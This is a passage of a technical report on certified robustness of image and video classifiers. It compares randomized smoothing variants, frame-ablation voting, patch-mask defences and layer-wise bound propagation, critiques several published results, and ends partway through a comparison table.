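This follows from the standard theorem. A change of length a to the first sub-image can lower its share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − a/σ), and a change of length b to the second works the same way. The class keeps its lead while the two shares add up to more than 1, which holds when a + b < σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)). For a given sum a + b, the total length of the attack, √(a² + b²), is smallest when a = b, which gives the factor 1/√2.

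If both networks have the same vote share p, the certified radius is √2σΦ⁻¹(p), which is 41% larger than standard smoothing gives for that share. At σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.91 instead of 0.64. But each network receives only half the pixels, so its vote share will usually be lower. For a linear classifier whose evidence is spread evenly over both sub-images, this cancels the gain. If the full image is at distance D from the decision boundary, each sub-image is D/√2 from its own boundary, and the combined radius is (1/√2)(D/√2 + D/√2) = D, the same as without the split.

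Splitting can therefore help if a trained network uses the full set of noisy pixels poorly. It also raises the sampling limit from 3.8σ to 5.4σ for 100,000 noisy copies, although each copy takes two network runs.

For an input split into equal halves, the upper bound on the radius from Xia and colleagues is larger than the bound for standard smoothing by a constant factor of √2. They claim a better rate as the input grows. Their bound falls in proportion to 1/√m + 1/√n, where m and n are the numbers of values in the two parts, while the standard bound falls as 1/√d. With equal halves, 1/√m + 1/√n is 2√2/√d, which falls at the same rate. With Gaussian noise at a fixed σ, the dimension cancels, as it did for the ℓ2 bound of Wu and colleagues, and the limit becomes 7.1σ instead of 5σ.

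At radius 0.5, the largest reported gains range from 2.0 to 10.1 points on CIFAR-10 and from 3.6 to 7.2 on ImageNet, depending on the training method. Five of these six gains come from split classifiers with σ = 0.18 or 0.36, while standard smoothing was limited to 0.25 and 0.5. The next table compares the methods using the same two noise levels for both. Consistency training trains a network to return the same answer for different noisy copies of an image.

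| Certified accuracy (%), standard / split | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 42.4 / 48.7 | 22.2 / 24.5 | 9.9 / 12.9 | 48.4 / 49.6 | 38.0 / 35.6 | 28.4 / 29.8 |
| Consistency training | 57.2 / 56.6 | 36.3 / 38.6 | 25.0 / 24.1 | 54.0 / 44.6 | 42.2 / 39.6 | 35.0 / 36.6 |
| Diffusion denoiser | 57.8 / 67.9 | 31.8 / 42.1 | 18.9 / 29.8 | 46.2 / 52.0 | 31.2 / 41.0 | 24.4 / 28.8 |

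With noise training, a gain of two to six points remains on CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet differences are about the size of the sampling error for 500 images. With consistency training, splitting lowers accuracy more often than it raises it.

On ImageNet with noise training, Xia and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 0% for standard smoothing and 21.0% for the split version at a radius of 2.0. Standard smoothing gets 0% only because sampling limits its certified radius to 1.9 at σ = 0.5. Cohen and colleagues had certified 19% at a radius of 2.0 by using more noise.

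The denoiser results look much better, but they depend on a step the theorem does not cover. Xia and colleagues recombine the two noisy sub-images before denoising, arguing that an attack on the classifier has little effect on the denoiser. Each network's vote then depends on all the pixels, so changing one sub-image can lower both shares at once.

The standard theorem still certifies this design, but with a smaller radius. A change of total length L can lower each share p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − L/σ), so the combined radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)), which is the published radius divided by √2. This correction was calculated from the theorem for this report and is not a published result. The table shows the denoiser results with the correction applied, alongside interpolated values for standard smoothing.

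| Certified accuracy with denoiser (%) at radius | 0.35 | 0.71 | 1.06 | 1.41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 66 | 47 | 30 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10, split and corrected | 68 | 42 | 30 | 21 |
| ImageNet, standard | 52 | 39 | 30 | 25 |
| ImageNet, split and corrected | 52 | 41 | 29 | 24 |

The advantage disappears almost entirely, so the only gain that holds up at equal σ is the modest one on CIFAR-10 with noise training.

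Splitting into more than two parts is harder to certify. Xia and colleagues show that finding the shortest attack is then no longer a convex problem, so an attack spread evenly over all parts may not be the shortest. For example, with three parts and shares of 0.999, an even attack must have length 5.35σ, but an attack on only two of the parts needs just 5.32σ.

For video, the obvious split sends the odd frames of a clip to one network and the even frames to another. If σ = 0.5 and the shares are 0.9 and 0.8, the clip gets a radius of 0.75. Standard smoothing of the whole clip would need p_A = 0.933 to match that radius. In a static scene with ideal averaging, both approaches give the same radius for the same reason as in the linear example. Splitting could give a larger radius if real video networks cannot average noise over all 16 frames.

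Splitting the video into odd and even frames would work badly for brief events. If an event appears in only one odd frame, the network for the even frames receives no evidence of it, and its low share can cancel a high share from the other network. Each network also receives video at half the frame rate, so fast objects move twice as far between frames. A denoiser that processes all frames together would bring back the problem with the combined certificate.

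### Adding noise in a smaller space

Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a few hundred numbers can describe a small photograph quite well. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) uses this to discard part of an attack. The method computes the principal components of the training images, which are the patterns along which the images vary most, and keeps the first k as the perpendicular, unit-length columns of a matrix U. The method then reduces an input x to the k numbers Uᵀx, adds Gaussian noise to them, rebuilds an image from the noisy numbers and classifies it.

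If the noisy votes give a radius R in the smaller space, the prediction stays the same for every change δ with

‖Uᵀδ‖ < R.

Uᵀδ is the part of the change δ that lies within the kept patterns. The rest never reaches the network, so it can be arbitrarily large. The certified region is therefore a cylinder, with a ball of radius R in the k kept directions and no limit in the other d − k.

The ordinary ℓ2 radius is still R, because an attacker can put the whole change into the kept patterns. Projected smoothing is the same as standard smoothing of a base classifier that projects its input first, because adding noise of equal strength to all pixels and then projecting gives the same distribution of noisy numbers. The certificate for projected smoothing also takes the projection into account.

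Since the radius does not show the benefit, Pfrommer and colleagues compare volumes. The cylinder is infinitely long, so they count only the part inside the cube of valid pixel values and prove a lower bound on its volume. The table gives the median volume for CIFAR-10 with k = 450 and for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, with k = 150. The last column gives the radius of a ball with the same volume.

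| Dataset and method | Smoothed classifier's clean accuracy | Median certified volume | Radius of a ball with this volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 87.8% | 10^−4377 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, projected | 85.8% | 10^−3175 | 1.2 |
| SVHN, standard | 92.6% | 10^−4280 | 0.5 |
| SVHN, projected | 91.4% | 10^−1578 | 4.1 |

A gain of 1,202 orders of magnitude in volume on CIFAR-10 is equivalent to increasing the radius by a factor of 2.5, because volume multiplies over 3,072 dimensions. The volume bound is also a poor indicator of R. It is largest when the radius in the formula is at most k/(2d), or 0.073 for CIFAR-10, so the method shrinks any larger radius to this value or below. Images certified at R = 0.1 and R = 1.0 can therefore get the same volume.

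Changes in the discarded directions can fool ordinary networks. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked a network without the projection, changing inputs only along the patterns that vary least, and fooled it about as often as a standard attack did, though it took roughly four times the ℓ∞ budget. Projection therefore removes a weakness, but attackers can use other directions more efficiently.

Calculating the volume took 16 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and needed too much memory for ImageNet-size images, so it would be infeasible for a video clip. The certificate can be used without the volume, because checking whether it covers a particular change δ only requires computing the length of Uᵀδ.

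Averaging the frames of a clip is also a projection. For 16 frames, the certified condition becomes

‖δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ₁₆‖/4 < R.

For the static scene from earlier, with σ = 1.0 and R = 1.28, the certificate covers an identical change to every frame up to a length of 0.32 per frame, as before. It now covers a change to a single frame up to a length of 5.12. It also covers a flicker of any strength that brightens the odd frames and darkens the even ones by the same amount, because these changes cancel out.

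Averaging all the frames also removes the motion. A projection could instead keep the slower changes over time at each pixel and discard only the fastest flicker. It would need no learned patterns, whereas storing 10,000 principal components of a 16-frame clip would take 24 gigabytes. How much accuracy a video network would lose with this projection is an open question.

A neural encoder could describe a video with fewer numbers than any linear projection, but smoothing its output does not give the same guarantee for pixels. The certificate only covers changes to the encoder's output up to a certain size, and the attacker changes pixels. A linear projection onto perpendicular unit patterns never makes a change larger, so a radius certified after the projection also holds for pixels. This does not carry over to a neural encoder, which may greatly enlarge some small pixel changes and can have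 adversarial examples of its own.

A radius in pixels requires a proven limit on how much the encoder can stretch a change to the video. If the encoder can lengthen a change by a factor of up to 10, a radius of 1.0 for the code guarantees only 0.1 for the video. Pfrommer and colleagues describe earlier work by Zeng and colleagues that avoids this loss with orthogonal encoders, which keep the radius the same in both spaces. The main purpose of that earlier work was faster sampling, and its certificate does not cover the large changes that the encoder discards.

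### More noise in some frames than in others

The standard theorem also extends to noise that varies over a clip. Let frame t have its own noise level σ_t, and divide all values in that frame by σ_t. The noise now has a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, and the attacker's change to frame t becomes δ_t/σ_t. The base classifier can multiply the values back before it runs the network, so the theorem applies to the rescaled clip. The prediction stays the same as long as

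‖δ₁‖²/σ₁² + ‖δ₂‖²/σ₂² + … + ‖δ_T‖²/σ_T² < Φ⁻¹(p_A)².

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result that converts a certificate for even noise into one for uneven noise, for several noise shapes and norms.

The table compares two example clips, both with p_A = 0.9. The first has 16 frames, four with σ = 0.25 and twelve with σ = 1.0. The second has σ = 0.25 throughout.

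| Attack | Certified length, even noise | Certified length, uneven noise |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four low-noise frames | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| One of the twelve high-noise frames | 0.32 | 1.28 |
| Equal changes to all 16 frames, total length | 0.32 | 0.59 |

The ℓ2 radius has to hold against the worst attack, so it stays at 0.32. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) states the general result that, for a given vote, this radius depends only on the smallest noise level.

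Uneven noise therefore cannot give a better ℓ2 radius than even noise at the smallest level. A base classifier that receives even noise could add the missing noise to the other frames itself and get the same p_A and radius. Uneven noise is useful when changes to some frames matter more than changes to others, or when a larger certified region is valuable in itself.

*ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) measures the volume of the certified region and chooses the noise for each input to maximise it. Hong and colleagues use an equivalent measure, the geometric mean of the noise levels times Φ⁻¹(p_A). This measure should not be read as a radius. In the example above it is 0.91, nearly three times the length at which the certificate already fails for changes to a low-noise frame.

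Hong and colleagues tested two ways of setting a single uneven noise pattern for all images. A fixed pattern with less noise in the centre of the picture improved the ordinary radii only slightly on MNIST and made them worse on CIFAR-10. Noise levels learned from the whole dataset improved the radii modestly and the volume measure greatly. Both results fit the argument about the smallest noise level. They got much larger gains by choosing the noise separately for each image, but that raises a different problem.

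### A noise level for each input

Some images stay recognisable under strong noise and others do not, so using one σ for all of them seems wasteful. But the theorem does not allow trying several values for each input and reporting the largest radius, because changing the input can change which σ is chosen. Suppose the search picks σ = 0.5 for a clean video and finds a radius of 0.64. An attacker then makes a change of length 0.1, and the search picks σ = 0.25 for the altered video. The certificate applies only to the vote at σ = 0.5, but the system now uses the vote at σ = 0.25, which may favour another class.

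Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) found in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* that the relative change in σ over a given distance has to be very small in high dimensions. They conclude that varying σ with the input has limited potential to improve on a constant σ, although it works well for small and medium-sized problems.

As with double sampling, a worst-case base classifier can distinguish two noise levels by the length of the noise, which has a relative standard deviation of about 1/√(2d). This is 1.3% for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.09% for a 16-frame clip. If σ changes from 0.25 for the original clip to 0.2502 for the altered one, the typical noise length shifts by about one standard deviation.

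*ANCER* and some related methods deal with this by storing the region certified for each input together with its noise level, and reusing that level for any later input that falls inside the region. Without this memory, the certificates are invalid. Pfrommer and colleagues object that the memory makes the classifier change after every input and depend on the order in which inputs arrive, so it is unclear which classifier the certificate applies to.

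Hong and colleagues' method does not use a memory. A small network takes the clean image and outputs a noise level and an average offset for every pixel, and the certificate then treats both as fixed. On CIFAR-10, they report certified accuracy of 65% at a radius of 2.25, compared with 23% for the best earlier method in their table. On ImageNet, they report 38% at a radius of 3.5, compared with 19%.

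They argue that the method is sound because the noise depends only on the clean image, not on the perturbation. This is correct for a classifier whose noise settings are frozen. But a deployed system receives only the altered image, so it would compute different settings, and the certificate does not cover that system.

In an extreme case, the small network could recognise the class of the clean image and add a strong pattern assigned to that class, and the main classifier could use only that pattern. If the pattern is held fixed, the vote is unanimous whatever the attacker does, so the certified radius is as large as sampling allows. In use, the pattern depends on the input, and an attacker only has to make the small network add the wrong one, which may take only a tiny change to the image. Hong and colleagues found large offsets wherever the noise was strong. This does not prove that their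 network encodes the class, but their certificate could not reveal it if it did.

In the dual smoothing method of Sun and colleagues, the classifier that picks σ is itself certified to make the same choice within a distance R_σ of the input. Within that distance, the system behaves like a standard smoothed classifier with a fixed σ, so the standard radius is valid up to R_σ. Beyond R_σ, the noise level may change to any value, so the limit found by Súkeník and colleagues does not apply.

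The classifier that picks σ chooses from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and itself always runs at a noise level of 1.0. Each of the two certificates gets half of the allowed failure probability α. This split barely reduces the radius, which falls from 2.290 to 2.288 with σ = 1.0, 100,000 copies and a vote share of 99%.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with the same pretrained denoiser and classifier in every row.

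| CIFAR-10 certified accuracy (%) at radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 for all images | 86.6 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 for all images | 73.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 for all images | 48.0 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| σ chosen for each image | 68.3 | 41.3 | 19.9 | 7.6 | 3.5 |

At every radius in the table, one of the fixed noise levels does better than the adaptive system, so the best fixed σ for that radius is the better choice for someone who cares about only one. The adaptive system is for users who want reasonable certificates at both small and large radii from one classifier. Fine-tuning the classifier raises its certified accuracy to 45.3% at a radius of 0.5 and 6.7% at 2.0.

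Certifying an image with 10,000 noisy copies took 22.6 seconds instead of 14.1. Training adds more computation, because the classifier that picks σ needs examples labelled with their best noise level. Producing these labels for ImageNet took 42 hours on 128 graphics processors, even with only 100 noisy copies of each image at each noise level.

A video version would require the same amount of training, multiplied by the number of clips. The predictions of the classifier that picks the noise level would also have to be stable at σ = 1.0, where the UCF-101 networks had their lowest certified accuracy. But its task is easier than recognising actions, since it might only need to estimate how much movement a clip contains.

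The same construction could adapt uneven noise over frames to the video. A smoothed classifier would choose among a few fixed patterns, such as less noise in the first, middle or last part of the clip. If its choice is certified up to R_σ, the prediction holds for every change that is shorter than R_σ and also satisfies the condition for uneven noise. The frames that show the action could then get less noise wherever they occur in the clip, without the flaw in the method of Hong and colleagues.

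## Guarantees when an attacker can change only some frames or regions

Many realistic attacks on video make large changes to a few frames, or to one part of the picture, and leave most of the video unchanged, rather than making faint changes to every frame.

One colour frame of 112 × 112 pixels has 37,632 values. If an attacker replaces the frame with an unrelated picture and a typical value changes by 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the change has an ℓ2 length of about 48. A sticker of 10 × 10 pixels covers less than 1% of the frame. If it changes every value beneath it by 0.5, the change has a length of 8.7 in one frame and 35 over a 16-frame clip. Certifying the clip against this sticker with 100,000 noisy copies would require σ above 9, which is nine times the range from black to white.

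Attackers can also learn which parts of a video to change. *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* presents an attack in which two cooperating agents learn to find where a video classifier is most sensitive, one searching for frames and the other for regions.

A guarantee against such attacks should hold for any change to a limited number of frames or a limited region. These changes can be too large for noise to hide. A classifier can instead classify many partial views of the video, most of which leave out the altered part, and return the most common prediction.

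### Voting on random subsets of frames

Levine and Feizi introduced this idea for images as randomized ablation, which deletes random pixels. In a video, the natural unit to delete is a frame. Many times over, the smoothed classifier draws k of the T frames at random and runs the base classifier on them in their original order. It returns the class with the most votes.

Suppose an attacker replaces m frames. If a subset contains none of them, it is the same before and after the attack, so its vote cannot change. The attack affects only the subsets that contain at least one replaced frame. A random subset does so with probability

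Δ = 1 − C(T − m, k)/C(T, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the worst case, all the affected subsets voted for the leading class before the attack and vote for the runner-up afterwards. The leader then loses a share Δ and the runner-up gains Δ, so the prediction stands as long as

p_A − p_B > 2Δ.

The lead p_A − p_B cannot exceed 1, so certification is impossible once Δ reaches 1/2. If the runner-up could have all the remaining votes, certification requires p_A > 1/2 + Δ.

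For a clip of T = 16 frames and subsets of k = 2, there are 120 possible pairs of frames.

| Frames replaced (m) | Pairs that avoid them | Δ | p_A must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 91 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 78 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 66 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 55 | 0.54 | nothing certifiable |

A program can run the base classifier on all 120 pairs of frames. The vote shares are then exact, so the certificate needs no confidence bound or failure probability α. A 16-frame clip has at most 12,870 subsets of any one size, fewer than the 100,000 noisy copies used for a standard certificate. If the program also records the class predicted from each pair, it can check every choice of m frames separately, which can enlarge the guarantee but never shrink it.

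Smaller subsets tolerate more replaced frames but give the network less information. On a 16-frame clip, a unanimous vote is guaranteed to hold if an attacker replaces up to seven frames with k = 1, four with k = 2 and two with k = 4. With k = 8, half of all subsets contain any given frame, so the guarantee does not cover even one replaced frame. Showing movement takes at least two frames, and two in the right order can be enough to tell a door opening from a door closing.

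The same counting shows how many frames must contain the evidence for a class. Suppose the network recognises an action whenever at least one of the two frames it receives shows it. If five of the 16 frames show the action, 54% of the pairs include at least one of them, a bare majority. To certify against one replaced frame, the action must appear in seven frames, assuming the remaining votes all go to one rival class. If the action appears in only two frames, the right class gets 24% of the votes and will probably lose, but an attacker who replaced those two frames would remove the action from the video anyway.

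### Long videos and high resolutions

When the video is much longer than the subsets, drawing frames without replacement is nearly the same as drawing them independently. Each draw avoids the replaced frames with probability 1 − m/T, so

Δ ≈ 1 − (1 − m/T)^k.

For long videos, the result therefore depends on the subset size k and the fraction of frames the attacker replaces. Setting Δ to one half gives 1 − 2^(−1/k), the largest fraction that a unanimous vote could withstand.

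| Frames per subset (k) | Largest fraction replaced | Largest number out of 250 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 124 |
| 2 | 29% | 73 |
| 5 | 13% | 32 |
| 16 | 4.2% | 10 |
| 64 | 1.1% | 2 |

The calculation counts each replaced frame once, however many pixels it has and however much their values change. Higher resolution can affect the certificate only by changing how well the network recognises the video from k frames.

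A network that needs a full clip of 16 frames could still tolerate ten replaced frames out of 250, or 0.4 seconds of video at 25 frames per second. However, the frames in each subset would be scattered over the whole ten seconds, so the network would have to learn to classify them without smooth motion.

### A test with video and sound

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) applied deletion to networks that take several kinds of input at once. One test used RAVDESS, a collection of recordings in which actors express eight emotions. Each recording had 108 image frames and 79,380 audio frames, and each vote used a random sample of five image frames and 1,000 audio frames. Networks trained on complete recordings did poorly on such small samples, so Wang and colleagues trained theirs on recordings with at least 95% of each kind of input deleted.

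A vote is unaffected by the attack only if it uses no changed image or audio frames, so 1 − Δ is the chance of using no changed image frames times the chance of using no changed audio frames. With eight changed frames of each kind, the product is 0.675 × 0.904 = 0.61, so Δ is 0.39. At this level, the smoothed classifier certified the correct emotion for more than 40% of the recordings. With ten changed frames of each kind, it certified none.

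The sudden drop occurs because Wang and colleagues used only 100 votes per recording. With α = 0.001 divided among the classes, even a unanimous vote then proves a lead of only about 0.83. Ten changed frames of each kind give Δ = 0.46 and require a lead of 0.93, so no recording could have been certified, however good the network was. With 10,000 unanimous votes, a recording could have been certified even against 11 changed frames of each kind.

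The small number of votes also distorts the comparison with randomized ablation, the older method. Wang and colleagues adapted it by drawing 3,000 elements from the images and sound together, and it certified no recordings at eight changed frames of each kind. Such a sample includes at least one of the 16 attacked elements with probability 0.46, so the method needed a lead of 0.92, which 100 votes are also too few to prove. Its score of zero therefore doesn't show how it would do with more votes.

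Inserting or removing frames does less damage than replacing them. Certified accuracy stayed above 40% with ten inserted frames and above 60% with ten removed frames. Removing frames eliminates some subsets but creates no new ones, so the required lead is Δ instead of 2Δ.

The experiment confirms that deletion can certify real video against arbitrary changes to a handful of frames. Eight frames are about 7% of each recording. But five frames are usually a fair sample here, because an actor's face shows much the same emotion throughout a recording. Deletion would be harder to use on actions that last a few frames or are recognisable only from movement.

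### Voting on consecutive frames

To preserve motion information, the classifier can vote on windows of consecutive frames. These windows resemble the overlapping sub-videos of Smooth-Reduce, but without noise. The counting argument still holds, but the result depends on where the replaced frames lie.

A 250-frame video contains 235 windows of 16 frames. If an attacker replaces a block of m consecutive frames, at most m + 15 windows contain a replaced frame. If all the windows originally vote for the same class, the attacker therefore cannot change the result by replacing up to 102 consecutive frames, or about four seconds. If 80% of the windows vote for the right class and the rest for a single rival, the limit is 55 frames.

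An attacker does much better by spreading out the replaced frames. Each isolated frame lies in up to 16 windows, so a unanimous vote withstands only seven replaced frames, compared with ten for random subsets of 16 frames. Windows therefore work better against a spliced-in scene or a camera covered for a few seconds, while random subsets work better against isolated replacements. Running all 235 windows takes less than half a second at the assumed speed of 500 clips per second, and the proof requires no sampling.

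### Masks against stickers

Deleting frames does not help against a sticker in the scene, because the sticker appears in every subset of frames. Patch defences instead hide parts of the picture. They usually assume a single rectangular patch of known maximum size, which may appear anywhere and contain anything.

PatchCleanser, by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one covers the patch wherever it is. It classifies one copy of the picture per mask. If all the copies get the same class, it returns that class, which the patch cannot have caused because at least one copy does not show it. If the copies disagree, it applies every second mask in turn to each copy in the minority. It returns a minority class only if a copy keeps that class under every second mask, and otherwise returns the majority class.

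The certificate requires the network to classify the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. If the first mask hides the patch, the network's answer stays correct whatever second mask the procedure adds. If the first mask leaves the patch visible and the network misclassifies the picture, its answer changes when a second mask hides the patch, so the procedure rejects the wrong answer. The proof is deterministic and works for any network.

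*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the following ImageNet results for a square patch about 32 pixels wide, which covers 2% of the pixels. Two older methods, PatchGuard and derandomized smoothing, limit how much of the picture can influence each part of the vote.

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Derandomized smoothing | 44.4 | 14.0 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6 | 26.0 |
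| PatchCleanser, vision transformer | 83.9 | 62.1 |
| CertMask, vision transformer | 84.5 | 75.5 (claimed) |

The undefended transformer has a clean accuracy of 84.8%, and PatchCleanser lowers it by less than one percentage point. A patch of this size can change the image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 55, about a hundred times the radius of 0.5 in the Gaussian results for ImageNet. The guarantee can allow a far larger change because it assumes the attacker controls only one small square.

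CertMask replaces the two rounds with one. In the main experiments, its masks cover every possible patch position six times. If the predictions for the masked copies disagree and one class appears exactly six times, the method returns that class. Otherwise, it returns the majority class. The idea is that the six copies without the patch give the right answer and the attacker controls the others.

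Lyu and colleagues prove theorems about how many masks cover the patch, but they do not prove that the final answer stays the same. An attacker who controls the remaining copies could make one of them return the right class. The right class would then appear seven times, so the special rule would not apply and the method would return the majority class. The 75.5% is therefore weaker evidence than PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

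Lyu and colleagues name video as future work. Extending the method to video is simple when the camera and the sticker are both still, because each mask can hide the same area in every frame, so the number of masks is the same as for a picture. With 36 masks, for example, PatchCleanser's certificate requires testing 666 combinations of one or two masks. For the 12-clip video used in the compute calculations, this takes about 8,000 clip runs, or 16 seconds, compared with 40 minutes for standard smoothing.

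A fixed mask must be larger if the sticker moves. A sticker 12 pixels wide that moves up to two pixels per frame can travel 30 pixels in a 16-frame clip, so the mask must hide an area of up to 42 × 42 pixels, or 14% of a 112 × 112 frame, for the whole clip. Masks that follow the sticker could be smaller, but the set of masks must include every path the sticker might take. A program that tracks the sticker would need fewer masks, but it would rely on the attacked video, so an attacker might fool the tracker as well.

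### Bounding every layer instead of voting

Other methods prove robustness from the network's weights. They start from the set of all inputs the attacker could produce and calculate, layer by layer, a set guaranteed to contain every possible output. If the right class has the highest score everywhere in the final set, no allowed attack can succeed. These methods use no noise or voting, and the proof applies to the original network. However, the calculated sets usually grow faster than the true ones, until they are too large to prove anything.

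*Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska, 2019), an early attempt on video, used a somewhat different approach based on search. It measured attacks by how much they change the optical flow, the apparent motion of each pixel from one frame to the next. Its network used VGG16, a standard image network, to process one frame per second of each UCF-101 video, and a recurrent network to combine the results.

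The method places a grid over the possible changes to the flow. If the grid points are close enough together, checking them also covers the changes in between, because a Lipschitz constant limits how fast the network's scores can change. Two searches then bound the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction. One looks for an adversarial example, whose size is an upper bound. The other raises the lower bound by ruling out progressively larger changes.

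For a video of a hammer throw, the search had proved safety only up to an ℓ2 size of 53 after 1,000 steps, while the adversarial example had a size of 5,670, so the true limit could lie anywhere between the two. For a gymnastics video, the bounds were 147 and 2,100. Computing the gradients for the upper bound took about 30 minutes per frame, and later updates of the lower bound could take hours.

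These distances measure motion, so they are not comparable with radii in pixel values. The attacks alter the optical flow and apply it to the original frames, which does not describe a sticker or a replaced frame. Wu and Kwiatkowska also calculate the necessary grid spacing for pixel changes but do not work out how it translates to optical flow, and the published lower bounds depend on that translation.

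In *Robustness Verification of Video Classification Neural Networks*, Sasaki, Lopez and colleagues (2025) follow the allowed set through the network directly. Their method, VideoStar, extends the image method from Tran, Bak and colleagues' *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*. VideoStar represents the set as one central video plus weighted combinations of other videos, with linear limits on the weights. Finding each neuron's range means solving two optimisation problems, which is precise but slow.

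On short videos made from pictures of traffic signs, VideoStar verified 91% of 215 samples for changes of up to one grey level, 75% for two and 57% for three. The average time per video rose from 222 seconds to 1,044. These figures come from a comparison in *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks* (Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio, 2026), which proposes a faster method.

### Changes that all frames share

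Spatio-Temporal Bound Propagation (STBP), by Varghese and colleagues, builds on interval bound propagation, which assigns a range to every input value and calculates the resulting range of every neuron. Intervals are fast to compute but don't capture how values are related. For example, an attacker who adds the same overlay to every frame changes every frame equally, but ordinary intervals also allow for brightening in one frame and darkening in the next.

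Suppose a first-layer neuron multiplies the same pixel in three consecutive frames by 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2. If each pixel value can change by up to ε independently, the neuron's output can change by up to (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2)ε = ε. If all three values must change by the same amount, the effects partly cancel and the output can change by at most (0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2)ε = 0.4ε.

In general, STBP treats all linked values as one variable and adds up their weights. If α_r is the sum of the weights for variable r, and this variable can change by up to ε_r, the neuron's output lies between

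z − Σ ε_r|α_r| and z + Σ ε_r|α_r|,

where z is the output for the clean video. These limits are exact, because the attacker can reach them by pushing each variable to whichever end of its range raises or lowers the output most. In a test on toy videos of handwritten digits, the first-layer ranges were about 1.2 times narrower than ordinary intervals, and most of the advantage survived in later layers. The exact calculation is useful only in the first layer, since the outputs no longer change by equal amounts after the first non-linear step.

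Varghese and colleagues offer three ways to continue through the rest of the network:

- STBP-IBP uses ordinary intervals and gives a valid proof.
- STBP-Lipschitz limits how much each later layer can enlarge a change. It also gives a valid proof, and was the tighter of the two in the digit test.
- STBP-LJ encloses the first-layer ranges in an ellipsoid, runs the network on sample points from its surface and records the range of the outputs. A finite sample can miss the worst case, so the result is only an estimate.

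For action recognition, they trained a 3D network with nine layers, two of them convolutional, on 30 frames from each UCF-101 video. At a resolution of 256 × 342, its clean accuracy was 50.8%. They then shrank the frames to 32 × 32 pixels and kept only 55 classes, which raised clean accuracy to 74.41%. But the results tables list only five outputs for this network. UCF-101 also groups its actions into five broad categories, so the network may have predicted those. Random guessing would then score 20%, instead of about 2% with 55 classes.

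The table gives certified accuracy on 500 of these videos. CROWN-IBP is a tighter version of interval propagation, but it still allows every value to change independently. The grey levels are calculated assuming pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Largest change per value (ε) | In grey levels | Intervals | CROWN-IBP | STBP-Lipschitz, shared changes | STBP-Lipschitz, shared changes in a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
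| 0.1 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 0 | 0 | 7.3 | 12.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 0 | 2.1 | 18.4 | 19.4 |
| 0.0001 | 0.026 | 20.0 | 49.9 | 48.6 | 61.9 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0026 | 26.4 | 63.5 | 67.3 | 71.8 |

Varghese and colleagues report that STBP-Lipschitz achieves up to 1.7 times the certified accuracy of interval bounds. This matches their results on toy digit videos, where STBP-Lipschitz certified 91.2% and interval bounds certified 53.2% at ε = 0.0001. On UCF-101 at the same ε, STBP-Lipschitz has 2.4 times the certified accuracy of interval bounds, but CROWN-IBP certifies slightly more videos than STBP-Lipschitz does without the patch restriction.

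CROWN-IBP's guarantee also covers more possible changes to each video. An attacker who can make independent changes can also make any shared change, although Varghese and colleagues describe shared changes as the richer threat. Some of STBP's advantage over the other methods therefore comes from proving a weaker guarantee, which may be enough for an overlay or a sticker in front of a fixed camera.

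The certified changes are too faint to represent a real sticker, though. With the patch restriction, the method certified 12.3% of videos for changes of 2.6 grey levels and 2.6% for changes of 26 levels. A sticker often changes pixels by a hundred levels or more. Mask defences don't limit how much the pixels can change, because they remove the patch's content.

Gaussian smoothing might cover the same faint changes. If all 92,160 values of one of these videos change by 0.0001, the total ℓ2 length is 0.03. At σ = 0.25, a smoothed classifier covers this change if p_A is above 0.55. Its guarantee also includes independent changes. For a change of 0.001, p_A would have to exceed 0.89. Varghese and colleagues did not test smoothing, so it is unclear how often a network could reach these values on noisy 32 × 32 frames. STBP-Lipschitz is much faster, at about half a second per video.

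The comparison with VideoStar uses STBP-LJ, the variant that gives no proof. In the reported results, it classed 99.98%, 93.1% and 91.2% of the traffic-sign videos as robust to changes of one, two and three grey levels, in less than 0.2 seconds each. VideoStar's percentages are lower, but they count videos proved robust, so the difference does not show that STBP verifies more videos. The two methods also ran on different networks and hardware. The 99.98% figure cannot be a share of 215 videos, because one failure would lower it to 99.5%.

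### Matching the proof to the attack

The methods differ in which attacks they cover, whether the proof involves sampling, and how large a network they can handle.

| Method | Attacks covered | Proof | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
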